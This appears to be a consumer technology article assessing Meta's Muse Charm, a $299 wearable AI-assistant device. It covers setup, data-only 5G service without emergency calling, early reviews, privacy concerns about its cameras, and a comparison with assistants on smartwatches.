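Setting up Charm requires a phone, a Wi-Fi network and two apps. The owner pairs the device and manages its settings in the Meta AI app, then finishes setup in the Muse app, which controls the agent's preferences and connected accounts. GeekRadar warns that Wi-Fi is necessary during setup even for people who plan to rely on the mobile network.

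After that, Charm automatically connects over Wi-Fi if it can, then over its built-in 5G service from the American mobile operator Verizon. If neither is available, it can connect through a paired phone over Bluetooth. A Wear OS watch generally tries the phone first.

The price includes 12 months of mobile data, starting when the owner activates the service. The offer is open until 31 December 2027. Meta says speeds may fall after a certain amount of use each month, but it hasn't said how much use, or what the service will cost after the first year, so the full cost of owning a Charm isn't yet known. People who use it only at home or in an office can let the service lapse and stay on Wi-Fi.

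The Verizon service carries only data, so Charm cannot make ordinary phone calls, send text messages or contact the emergency services. A runner who twisted an ankle could ask Muse to email a friend but could not call 911. An Apple Watch with a mobile connection can call 911, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants to leave their phone at home and still be able to call for help.

### The first verdicts

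Early opinions are divided over whether Charm needs to exist. TechRadar's *I just met Meta’s Muse Charm* calls it "fun, useful, and not at all weird" in its headline. That is a first impression, and it would take weeks of use to judge the battery life or notice a habit of forgetting it at home.

Gizchina considers Charm an interesting experiment but doubts that everyone needs a separate gadget for an AI assistant, since a phone could do most of the same things. It considers the 5G connection Charm's strongest advantage. Hutchinson says Meta is pitching Charm as a way for people to hand over tasks as they think of them, which could make the agent more useful overall. The same argument applies to the watch apps, which cost nothing extra.

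In a passage Hutchinson quotes, Meta says Charm is for times when people are away from their phone or computer, or not wearing their AI glasses. The passage doesn't mention watches, though Meta had released the watch apps less than four weeks earlier. Meta may have left watches out to keep the sentence short, but a watch is the most obvious alternative to Charm for anyone who owns one.

Hutchinson also points out that many businesses have banned Meta's glasses because the wearer could record people without their knowledge, and that the British parliament was about to ban smart glasses and other wearable devices that can record. Charm is less discreet than glasses, since its owner has to hold it up to take a picture. But it has two cameras and a note-taking function, so places with such rules may well ban it too.

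Other companies have struggled to sell a separate device for AI. Tsai's post links to the story of Humane, a start-up whose Ai Pin badge cost $699 plus $24 a month. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of the company, and the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers ten days later. Charm costs less than half as much as the Ai Pin did and gives access to Muse, which millions of people already use elsewhere. If Meta gave up on Charm, owners would lose the device but could still use Muse.

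### Should a watch owner buy one?

For someone who already has Muse on a watch, Charm's clearest additions are the cameras, the meeting notes and a button that always opens Muse. Charm also has a documented way to work without a phone, through its 5G connection. If Muse still replies on the watch when the phone is switched off, the owner already has most of what that connection offers.

Muse is the same agent on Charm as on a watch, so it will not search faster, remember more or make fewer mistakes. The buyer also has another device to carry and to charge each day. Meta's published specifications list no heart-rate sensor or other health tracking, so Charm does not replace the watch.

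The Muse Charm makes more sense for people who use Muse many times a day and don't like wearing a watch, or who often want to show Muse things. Most other watch owners can reasonably wait for longer reviews and for the price of the data plan, and use the free app in the meantime.

| | How to open it | Personal information | Typical actions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse on a watch | App, or a complication on Apple Watch | Accounts the user connects, and Muse's stored notes | Long errands in Meta's cloud; approval on the watch unconfirmed | None |
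| Gemini on Wear OS | "Hey Google", a button or the app | Gmail, Calendar and other connected services | Reminders, messages, playlists | None |
| Siri AI on Apple Watch | Spoken name, Digital Crown or the app | Notes, messages and other data in the user's apps | Quick actions in apps, online questions | None |
| Muse Charm | Side button with fingerprint sensor | Same as Muse on a watch, plus pictures from its cameras | Same errands, plus meeting notes; owner can approve actions | $299, then a data plan after 12 months for mobile use |
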